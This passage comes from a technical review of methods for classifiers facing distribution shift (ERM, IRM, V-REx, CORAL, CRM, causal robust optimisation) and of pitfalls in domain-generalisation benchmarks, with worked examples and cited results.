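If the adversary can respond to each model, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero. If the adversary has to fix its whole sequence in advance, the best guarantee on total regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. A noisy variant of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the total loss before minimising it, achieves that rate if it can solve the non-convex problem in each round. But Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that making average regret shrink to zero is NP-hard even against this weaker adversary, so there is probably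 no efficient algorithm for it.

These results concern how regret grows over many rounds of retraining. They don't show that ERM gives the best fixed model for the next hospital, and they don't cover ordinary neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Still, they suggest that reweighting the training environments does not by itself justify abandoning ERM. A method that improves on ERM needs further assumptions.

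### If some relation to the label is stable

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that some features predict the label in the same way everywhere. They imagine photographs of cows and camels from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do, but the animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both. Comparing the countries therefore shows that the background is the less reliable clue, which can't be seen once the photographs are pooled.

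IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$, the features that a network computes from its input, for which one classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \; \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

Checking this condition exactly would require solving another training problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

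$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|^2 \Big]$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole model, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The gradient at $w = 1$ measures whether making the predictions more or less confident would reduce the loss in that environment.

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows how the penalty works. Code the label, colour and shape each as 1 or −1, and let a model predict the label by multiplying one of the two clues by a constant. With half the squared error as the loss, the best constants are as follows:

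| Clue | 90% environment | 80% environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No constant for colour is best in both environments. A compromise of 0.7 gives gradients of −0.07 and 0.07, so the penalty is $0.0098\lambda$. The shape model has no penalty, but its total loss is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the compromise. The shape model therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.5.

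Unlike V-REx, IRM doesn't require equal losses, so it can still work when one hospital has noisier labels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* found that IRM succeeded and V-REx did poorly in simulations where the noise varied between environments. V-REx did better than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST where the frequencies of the classes, digits or shades also changed. In strongly imbalanced cases, IRM beat chance with none of 340 random combinations of settings, while V-REx did so with between 2% and 24% of them.

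The scaling test in IRMv1 is much weaker than the original IRM condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the training environments but only 10% at test. The table shows the loss of each method's solution, with the scaling condition enforced exactly in the last row.

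| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scaling condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last solution still uses colour, and its test loss is higher than ERM's. It meets the scaling condition no matter how strongly colour predicts the label, so even infinitely many environments of this kind would not rule it out. All three solutions have the same accuracy here, because they make the same yes-or-no predictions with different degrees of confidence.

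Having too few environments is often a more serious obstacle. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model with stable features and "environmental" features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. When the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best stable predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise its solution relies on environmental features, even with unlimited data. By this count, the three training hospitals in the tumour example would be enough for at most two environmental features, and images are likely to contain many more.

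The non-linear case is worse because a model can almost satisfy IRM's penalty and match the stable predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like ERM in an environment far from the training ones. The paper extends these results to related objectives, including the variance penalty in V-REx.

### If feature distributions should match

If hospitals stain their slides differently but see similar tissue and similar proportions of tumours, a team could try to learn features whose distribution is the same across hospitals. CORAL is a simple way to do this. *Deep CORAL* (2016) introduced the neural-network version for domain adaptation, where a team has unlabelled data from its target. When the target environment is unseen, researchers apply the same idea across the training domains.

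CORAL adds a penalty to the usual classification loss. For two domains with feature covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. Suppose that two features each have a variance of 1 in both domains, but their covariance is 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. Two entries differ by 0.6, so the penalty is 0.72/16, or 0.045. The network can reduce it by changing how it computes the features.

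Distributions with equal covariances can still differ. For example, a feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limit but reports that matching covariances works fairly well in practice.

Perfect matching would create a worse problem if the domains had different proportions of each label. Suppose that half of the patches at hospital A contain tumour but only 10% of those at hospital B do. If the features have identical distributions, any classifier that uses them must predict tumour equally often at both hospitals. Whatever that rate is, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40%. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general form of this lower bound. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional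 Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from it that when label proportions differ, aligning the features better makes the combined error worse.

Aligning features can fail even when the domains have equal label proportions, because it can match one domain's tumours with another's healthy tissue. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples in which ERM on the source data beats methods that learn matching features. CORAL is therefore most plausible as a choice when the domains differ in appearance but have similar mixes of cases.

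### If only the combination is new

When a group is missing but its attribute values are familiar, a team can make a more specific assumption. Mahajan and colleagues assume that each attribute contributes separately to a score, or energy, which is low when an image fits that attribute well. For a group $z$ with attributes $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the distribution of images is

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)} \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i)\Big)$$

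where $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In Waterbirds, one energy measures the fit with the bird type and the other the fit with the background. If the training data lack waterbirds on land, the missing group's energy follows from the other three:

$$E_{\text{waterbird, land}} = E_{\text{landbird, land}} - E_{\text{landbird, water}} + E_{\text{waterbird, water}}$$

The landbird and water terms cancel. Here is the calculation for an invented photograph of a waterbird on land:

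| Group | Bird energy | Background energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Landbird on water | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Waterbird on land (missing) | 1 | 1 | 5 − 7 + 4 = 2 |

The missing group has the lowest energy, so it fits the photograph best. The weights of +1, −1 and +1 resemble those in MM-REx, but they apply to energies, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so the resulting distribution has no negative probabilities.

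CRM turns this into a classifier in four steps:

1. Train a network to predict bird type and background together. Each group's score combines its energies with the group's training frequency and a learned offset.
2. Use the training images to calculate a new offset for every group, including the missing one. The offset takes the place of $Z(z)$.
3. Replace the training frequencies with those expected at test time, or with equal frequencies if they are unknown.
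4. Calculate the probability of each group, and add the probabilities over backgrounds to predict the bird type.

When Mahajan and colleagues skipped the second step and kept the offsets from training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 78.7% to 55.7%.

The guarantee covers only groups that such a combination of the seen groups can produce. Training set 2 in the scanner example meets this condition because its three groups determine the fourth. A training set with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land doesn't, because the bird type always matches the background.

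With more attributes, a small share of the combinations can be enough. For $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, about $2c(md + d \log d)$ randomly chosen groups cover all $d^m$ combinations with probability above $1 - 1/c$. Five attributes with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, and the formula gives about 1,460 groups for 90% probability, although the proof requires $d$ to be sufficiently large.

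Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM by removing one group from the training and validation data but not from the test data. They repeated this for each group and averaged the worst-group accuracies. NICO++ already lacked some groups in its training data, so they removed those groups from its validation data.

| Dataset | ERM, group removed | GroupDRO, group removed | CRM, group removed | GroupDRO, original data | CRM, original data |
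|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.7% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 73.4% | 80.7% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 40.3% | 33.7% | 39.0% |

Removing a group lowered GroupDRO's score on Waterbirds by 45 points and CRM's by only 7. With all the groups present, GroupDRO scored slightly higher than CRM on Waterbirds and CelebA, so CRM's advantage on those datasets comes from handling the missing group. The MultiNLI comparison is less convincing, because GroupDRO scored 20 points below the result that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the full data. On NICO++, the difference is within the noise.

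Simpler corrections for group frequencies can come close to CRM. Logit Correction, for example, reached 75.5% on Waterbirds with a group removed, but only 57.4% on CelebA. When Mahajan and colleagues described CelebA's photographs with five attributes instead of two, CRM's lead over the next-best method grew from 14 to 28.9 points. CRM needs attribute labels for the training data, and it does not help with a new attribute value, such as an unfamiliar scanner.

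If unlabelled examples of the missing group are available, another option is to use them in training. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, removed the smallest group from the labelled training data and measured accuracy on that group alone. Their method trains several classifiers on random subsets of the labelled data and uses mixtures of the classifiers' predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled examples. It then trains a model for the worst mixture, while also allowing the unlabelled examples' features to shift slightly.

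| Method | Training data from the missing group | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| GroupDRO | None | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| CORAL | Unlabelled | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | Unlabelled | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| GroupDRO | Labelled | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

CORAL gained little on Waterbirds and fell below ERM on CelebA. The missing group contains only one label, so matching its features to those of the mixed training data is likely to mislead the model. Kim and colleagues' method came close to GroupDRO with labelled examples on two datasets but failed on Colored MNIST. Its scores depend on a small labelled validation set from the missing group. Without that set, its accuracy was 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA.

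### If part of the causal process is known

A team may know why the data could change but not by how much. Jalaldoust and colleagues use such knowledge to calculate an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new domain. The team draws a causal diagram showing which variables affect which, and marks the mechanisms that may differ in the new domain. An algorithm searches all causal models that reproduce the training data and keep the unmarked mechanisms the same in the new domain. The limit is the classifier's highest error under any of these models. For images, neural networks represent the mechanisms.

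In the earlier example with three classifiers, the one that used an unstable clue did no better than chance in one new domain. Across all the domains that the diagram allows, its error could reach about 90%. The other two classifiers had errors close to those in training.

In the diagram for Colored MNIST, the mechanism behind colour may change. The worst-case errors were about 95% for ERM, 90% for GroupDRO and 65% for IRM, compared with 25% for a classifier trained on greyscale images. All three methods could therefore do worse than random guessing in some domain consistent with the diagram.

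Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the limit for training, in a procedure called Causal Robust Optimization:

1. Find the possible domain in which the current classifier has the highest error.
2. Generate data from that domain and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error over the datasets in the collection.
4. Repeat until the worst-case error stops rising above the errors on the collected datasets.

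The third step applies GroupDRO's objective, with the generated domains as the groups. On Colored MNIST, the first generated domain linked one colour with the label and the second reversed the link. A classifier trained on both had to ignore colour, and its worst-case error fell to about 25%, the best possible. The other methods did not have the diagram, so their results aren't directly comparable.

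The limit is reliable only if the diagram is correct. If the team marks only colour as changeable but the new hospital also changes how it assigns labels, the true error can exceed the limit. The guarantee also assumes unlimited training data, and with images it depends on how well the neural networks fit.

### Whether the data can reveal a shortcut

Several of these methods rely on training environments that differ in informative ways. If colour matched the label 90% of the time in both Colored MNIST environments, comparing them could not show that colour is less stable than shape. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for a linear model with Gaussian data, no amount of data identifies the stable features if the spurious ones relate to the label in the same way in every environment.

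When the environments do differ, the data needed depend on how much. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions in the data, $k$ the number that are stable, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ the size of the differences in the spurious features. Under further conditions, including differences in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

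$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Halving the differences between environments quadruples the data needed, while doubling the number of environments only halves the examples needed from each. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

There may be no practical algorithm for finding the stable features, even when the data contain enough information to identify them. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems in which an exhaustive search finds these features from a moderate amount of data, but any efficient algorithm that did the same would also solve a problem they assume to be computationally hard. The result depends on that assumption and applies to the problems they constructed. In separate simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

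They also varied the training data on real benchmarks. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Training data | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Strong shared shortcut | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | No shared shortcut | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| CelebA | Strong shared shortcut | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | No shared shortcut | 89% | 90% | 91% |

On Waterbirds, changing the data raised ERM's accuracy by 16 points, while switching from ERM to GroupDRO on the original data raised accuracy by 11. The new data also had a weaker shortcut overall, so the 16-point gain can't be credited to diversity alone.

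A team can check how diverse its environments are before choosing a method. It trains a model with ERM, calculates how strongly each learned feature correlates with the label in each environment, and takes the difference between each feature's highest and lowest correlation. Zhou and colleagues use the median of these differences as a rough measure of diversity. On Colored MNIST, the median was 0.12 for similar environments and 0.45 for diverse ones. If it is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones.

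### When to stay with ERM

ERM is a sensible default when a team has only a few environments, when those environments are similar, or when nobody can say which relations will stay stable. In these cases, V-REx and IRM have little information to use, and neither has reliably beaten ERM on standard benchmarks.

The team can usually gain more by improving ERM's initial network or training data than by changing the objective. ERM's accuracy at a new hospital was much higher in the Camelyon17 experiments that started from a pretrained network, and newer training images improved its results on FMoW.

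New data should vary in the ways the team expects the environment to change. A tumour detector for hospitals with unfamiliar stains needs slides from laboratories with different staining methods, and another thousand slides from the same laboratory would add much less. If the team knows that a particular combination is missing, even a small labelled sample of it may help more than a new objective. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding the 56 labelled photographs of waterbirds on land raised GroupDRO's accuracy on that group from 61.4% to 90.6%.

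## How to judge or build a benchmark

Most of the evidence about GroupDRO and its alternatives comes from benchmarks, each consisting of a dataset, a split into training and test data, and a scoring rule. A benchmark can be labelled as testing one kind of shift but contain another. Even when the label is right, the score also depends on the metric, the validation data, the test examples and the data used to pretrain the network.

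### Names that don't match the shift

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) use "subpopulation shift" for a test on subpopulations that are absent from training. They group the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into superclasses such as "dog". They then randomly split each superclass's original classes between the training and test sets, so a model might train on poodles and terriers and be tested on recognising Dalmatians as dogs. Under the four-step procedure, this counts as domain generalisation. They note in a footnote that the same method could produce the milder shift, in which the breeds overlap and only their proportions change.

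*Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) requires that no test subpopulation occurs in training, whereas WILDS requires that every one does. SubpopBench includes datasets of both kinds. Living17, which comes from BREEDS, has test subpopulations that are absent from training, so GroupDRO's guarantee doesn't apply to it. A poor result there would not show that the guarantee fails in practice.

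The same dataset can also fall under different categories. DomainBed includes Colored MNIST among its domain generalisation datasets, while *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) lists it under subpopulation shift. Either category can be right, depending on whether the groups are the training environments or the combinations of colour and label.

Medina and colleagues list Spawrious under domain generalisation. It contains artificially generated pictures of dogs, and the background paired with each breed changes between training and testing, for example from dirt to beach. If other breeds appear on beaches in the training data, only the combination is new, and the problem is missing-combination shift. If no training picture shows a beach, the problem is domain generalisation. A table of counts for each combination of breed and background would show which case applies,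 so benchmark builders should publish such a table for the training, validation and test data.

### Averages, worst cases and harder domains

Average accuracy hid a weak group in the harder version of Spawrious that Medina and colleagues used, where ERM scored 77.4% on average but 54.9% on its worst group.

Averaging over test domains can hide a failure in one of them. DomainBed leaves out each of Colored MNIST's three environments in turn and averages the three results. ERM's average is 52%, which a model could get by guessing in all three environments or by scoring 73% in two and 10% in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports the second pattern, with high accuracy in the two environments where colour usually matches the label and poor accuracy in the one where it usually doesn't.

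Worst-domain accuracy has a different weakness, because the lowest score may belong to a domain that is hard for any model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports one DomainNet experiment with accuracies of 60.8% on photographs, 48.0% on sketches and 11.1% on quick drawings. The quick drawings would determine the worst-domain score, but a reader couldn't tell from that score alone whether the model did badly because the drawings were unfamiliar or because they were too crude to recognise.

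Koh and colleagues separate the two by keeping the evaluation data fixed and changing the training data. If $A(P \to T)$ is the accuracy on test set $T$ after training on data $P$, the cost of the shift is

$$A(\text{training and target domains} \to T) - A(\text{training domains} \to T)$$

Both terms use the same test examples, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. The two training sets should also be the same size. The FMoW-WILDS retraining experiment followed this design.

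*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) provides a rougher version for five DomainBed datasets. It compares an ERM model trained without the target domain with a reference model trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the target. Both models started from a version of CLIP, a network pretrained to match web images with their captions.

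| Dataset | ERM, target domain unseen | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 50.5% | 70.4% | 19.9 points |
| Office-Home | 75.0% | 86.2% | 11.2 points |
| PACS | 85.2% | 97.2% | 12.0 points |
| Terra Incognita | 39.0% | 92.4% | 53.4 points |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 87.9% | 10.0 points |

Training on images from the target camera removed almost 90% of ERM's errors on Terra Incognita. Training on images from the target domain removed only about 40% on DomainNet, so most of the errors there would probably remain even in a familiar domain. The comparison isn't exact, because the reference model had more training data and was tested only on the held-out 20% of the images. Camera traps also take several photographs of the same animal, so a random split may have put near-identical images in both the training and test sets.

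Even with this control, you can't tell from a score why an algorithm failed. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes splitting the error into components with different causes.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Every training method has settings to choose, and the choice requires validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three sources of validation data in DomainBed, each with its own assumption about the new domain:

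- **Training-domain validation** holds out some examples from every training domain and pools them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains once without each training domain, tests on the omitted one and averages the results. The team then retrains on all the domains with the best settings. This assumes that all domains, old and new, are draws from one common distribution over domains.
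- **Test-domain validation** uses examples from the test domain itself. It needs no assumption about how the domains are related, but the test domain is no longer unseen.

The choice can change which method looks better:

| Validation data | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
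| One training domain left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM's average is higher than ERM's only with test-domain validation, and the lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM's average is almost two points higher.

The colour and shape rules show what the validation data give away. Suppose that a team trains in the 90% and 80% environments of Colored MNIST and has to choose between the two rules:

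| Validation data | Colour rule | Shape rule | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both training environments | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Each training environment in turn | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Test environment | 10% | 75% | Shape |

A single accuracy figure from the test environment is enough to reveal that the link between colour and label has reversed. If that figure is used for validation, a method that can learn the link in either direction, depending on its settings, would appear to have solved the problem, even though the validation data determined which direction was selected.

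Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid way to benchmark, and they limit it to 20 evaluations on the test domain with no early stopping. They also recommend that an algorithm's designer specify how to choose its settings, because that choice, like training, requires an assumption.

Information about the test domain can leak into an experiment even when nobody validates on it, because researchers may already have narrowed the range of settings after seeing earlier test results. Yu and colleagues estimated how much a team could gain from such knowledge by comparing the highest test accuracy among all the settings with the test accuracy of the settings chosen on training domains. On one group of NICO++ domains, the difference was 1.26 points when they chose the settings separately for each test domain and 0.72 points when one choice had to serve three test domains.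 On a group of DomainNet domains, it fell from 0.82 to 0.53. They recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit them all.

Under subpopulation shift, if every group occurs in the training data, a validation set with labelled examples from every group doesn't reveal an unseen domain. It does use group labels, so Yu and colleagues count it as a form of test-domain validation when a method claims not to need those labels. If a benchmark tests a combination that is missing from the training data, the validation data must leave it out too, as in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments.

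According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that earlier gains in domain generalisation came largely from differences in evaluation rather than from better algorithms. The paper's own benchmark, for models that combine several kinds of input, uses the same networks, data splits, settings and model selection across nine methods.

### Test data that reward the shortcut

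A benchmark can have a new test domain, a sensible metric and clean validation data but fail to test whether a model relies on a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs from the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis. If the test domain is a new hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes in their X-rays, the model will score well there and still miss untreated patients.

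Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that their test data contain no change in a spurious correlation that would harm a model relying on it. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that a test is reliable only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the test data.

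The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose that a model classifies a random share $c$ of the images by colour and the rest by shape, which is right 75% of the time. If colour matches the label in a share $s$ of the images, the model's accuracy is

$$c\,s + (1-c) \times 0.75$$

The table compares three such models in the 90% training environment and three possible test environments.

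| Images classified by colour | Training, $s = 90\%$ | Test, $s = 80\%$ | Test, $s = 60\%$ | Test, $s = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

With $s = 80\%$, the link between colour and label is weaker than in training, but relying on colour still raises test accuracy. Relying on colour lowers test accuracy only when $s$ is below 75%, the accuracy of the shape rule. At 60%, the link hasn't reversed, but it is so weak that the model that ignores colour scores highest.

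In the 80% test environment, models with higher training-domain accuracy also have higher test accuracy. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. The formal version first passes both accuracies through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The pattern holds if there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

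$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{training domains}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{test domain}}(f))\big| \le \varepsilon$$

with $a$ positive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, describe it as a useful tool for model selection, since the better model on familiar data is then likely to be the better one on new data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the test data satisfy their conditions for exposing reliance on spurious features. Most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined still showed it. This may also explain why ERM does well on such benchmarks, because a method that removes shortcuts can gain little where the shortcuts still work.

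Accuracy on the line is evidence of misspecification, but its absence doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. The correlation can also vanish because the shift is too severe for anything learned in training to carry over, as Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) note in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*.

The result also depends on which models the researchers compare. An earlier large study found no case in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. Teney and colleagues compared a more varied set of models and found such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets.

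A benchmark that is misspecified for spurious correlations can still be a useful test of something else. In BREEDS, the networks that were more accurate on familiar subclasses also kept more of their accuracy on new ones. Even so, most networks' accuracy fell by more than 30%. People lost little accuracy on the new subclasses, though they did a simplified version of the task in which they chose between two superclasses at a time. BREEDS is therefore a difficult but solvable test of recognising new subclasses, whether or not it penalises shortcuts.

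A better test needs data in which a suspected shortcut stops working. The final version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic. The training data matter too. When *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* added a training environment in which colour matched the label only 20% of the time, accuracy in Colored MNIST's worst environment came much closer to the median. The training data now included a reversed link between colour and label, so the test environment was less unfamiliar to the models.

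### Failing subsets inside a good average

Accuracy on the line may hold for a test set as a whole but not for every part of it. In this invented example, a test set contains 80 ordinary images and 20 on which a shortcut misleads the model:

| Model | Accuracy in training domains | Ordinary test images | Misleading test images | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% | 60% | 68% |
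| Second | 80% | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Third | 90% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The third model is best overall and worst on the misleading images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets without any group labels. It has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the training domains, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from those domains.
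2. Record which test examples each network classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which test accuracy falls as training-domain accuracy rises.
4. Check the correlation using networks that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset would take too long, so the method gives each of the $d$ test examples a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For a subset of size $S$, the objective is

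$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^d} \; \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{training domains}},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{test}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\Big)^2$$

where $\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{test}}$ is accuracy on the selected examples. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. A value of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relation.

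| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset found | Share of the test set | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, one test hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| Camelyon17, another test hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
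| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. Networks that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In Terra Incognita, the omitted images, such as one of a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, tended to resemble the training data. The selected images included infrared photographs and pictures of partly hidden bobcats.

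OODSelect searches for subsets with a negative correlation and may find them by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect finds more than hard or mislabelled images. When the search and the final check used different families of networks, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held.

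These controls test whether the pattern extends to other networks, but not whether it extends to other images from the same domain. Networks can still do better than guessing when the correlation is negative, as every network did on the Camelyon17 subsets.

It is also hard to say what the selected examples have in common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used language and vision models to describe the differences, but the descriptions were inconsistent. Another objection is that a correlation that helps on average in the new domain shouldn't count as spurious. The researchers reply that it can still harm the people in the affected subset, the same concern that motivates worst-group accuracy.

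OODSelect requires labelled test data and a lot of compute, so it suits benchmark builders better than a team preparing a single model. Other researchers can use the published subsets to report a score for the subset alongside the score for the whole test set.

### Domains the network has already seen

Most networks tested on these benchmarks are pretrained, so a domain that is missing from the benchmark's training set may not be new to the network. The visual styles in PACS and DomainNet, for example, are all common on the web.

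*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how common renditions, such as drawings and paintings, are in LAION. LAION is a public collection of web images used to train versions of CLIP. The researchers labelled 19,000 of its images by hand and trained classifiers to distinguish renditions from natural images. Of the about 200 million images left after removing near-duplicates, at least 7.9%, or 16 million, were renditions. A less strict threshold gave 13.9%. The corresponding figures for ImageNet were 0.4% and 1.2%.

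Removing copies of the test images from the training data isn't enough, because other images in the same style remain. An earlier project deleted the LAION images most similar to several test sets, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP only on natural images, it did noticeably worse on renditions, so much of its apparent ability to handle a new style came from having seen that style in training. In several test sets, including DomainNet's paintings and clip art, at least 5% of the images also came from the opposite domain.

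ImageNet pretraining can affect a comparison too. Yu and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and retrained either only its last layer or the whole network. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen domains, and retraining everything gave 65.5%. Pretraining had apparently already provided most of what the task required. On PACS sketches, which look little like ImageNet, retraining everything did better, with 77.1% accuracy against 45.9% for the last layer alone.

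This evidence is indirect, because full retraining can also damage good features the network learned earlier. But when Yu and colleagues used a network pretrained on images without their labels, full retraining did better on Office-Home too, with 57.3% against 43.4%.

The ranking of algorithms also depended on the pretraining. When Yu and colleagues switched to pretraining without labels and tested on more domains at once where the data allowed, RSC rose from seventh to second of ten methods, Fishr fell from third to eighth, and GroupDRO fell from eighth to last. A benchmark meant to compare training objectives can therefore end up measuring how well they preserve pretrained features.

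Teterwak and colleagues divided DomainBed's test images by how well the pretrained network had already learned them. They scored each image by how closely the network's representation of it matched its representation of the correct label's text, then used a threshold to separate well-matched from poorly matched images. They discarded the lowest-scoring images, many of which had wrong labels, and the highest-scoring ones, which often contained the written label.

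| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Reference model, trained on the target domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% |

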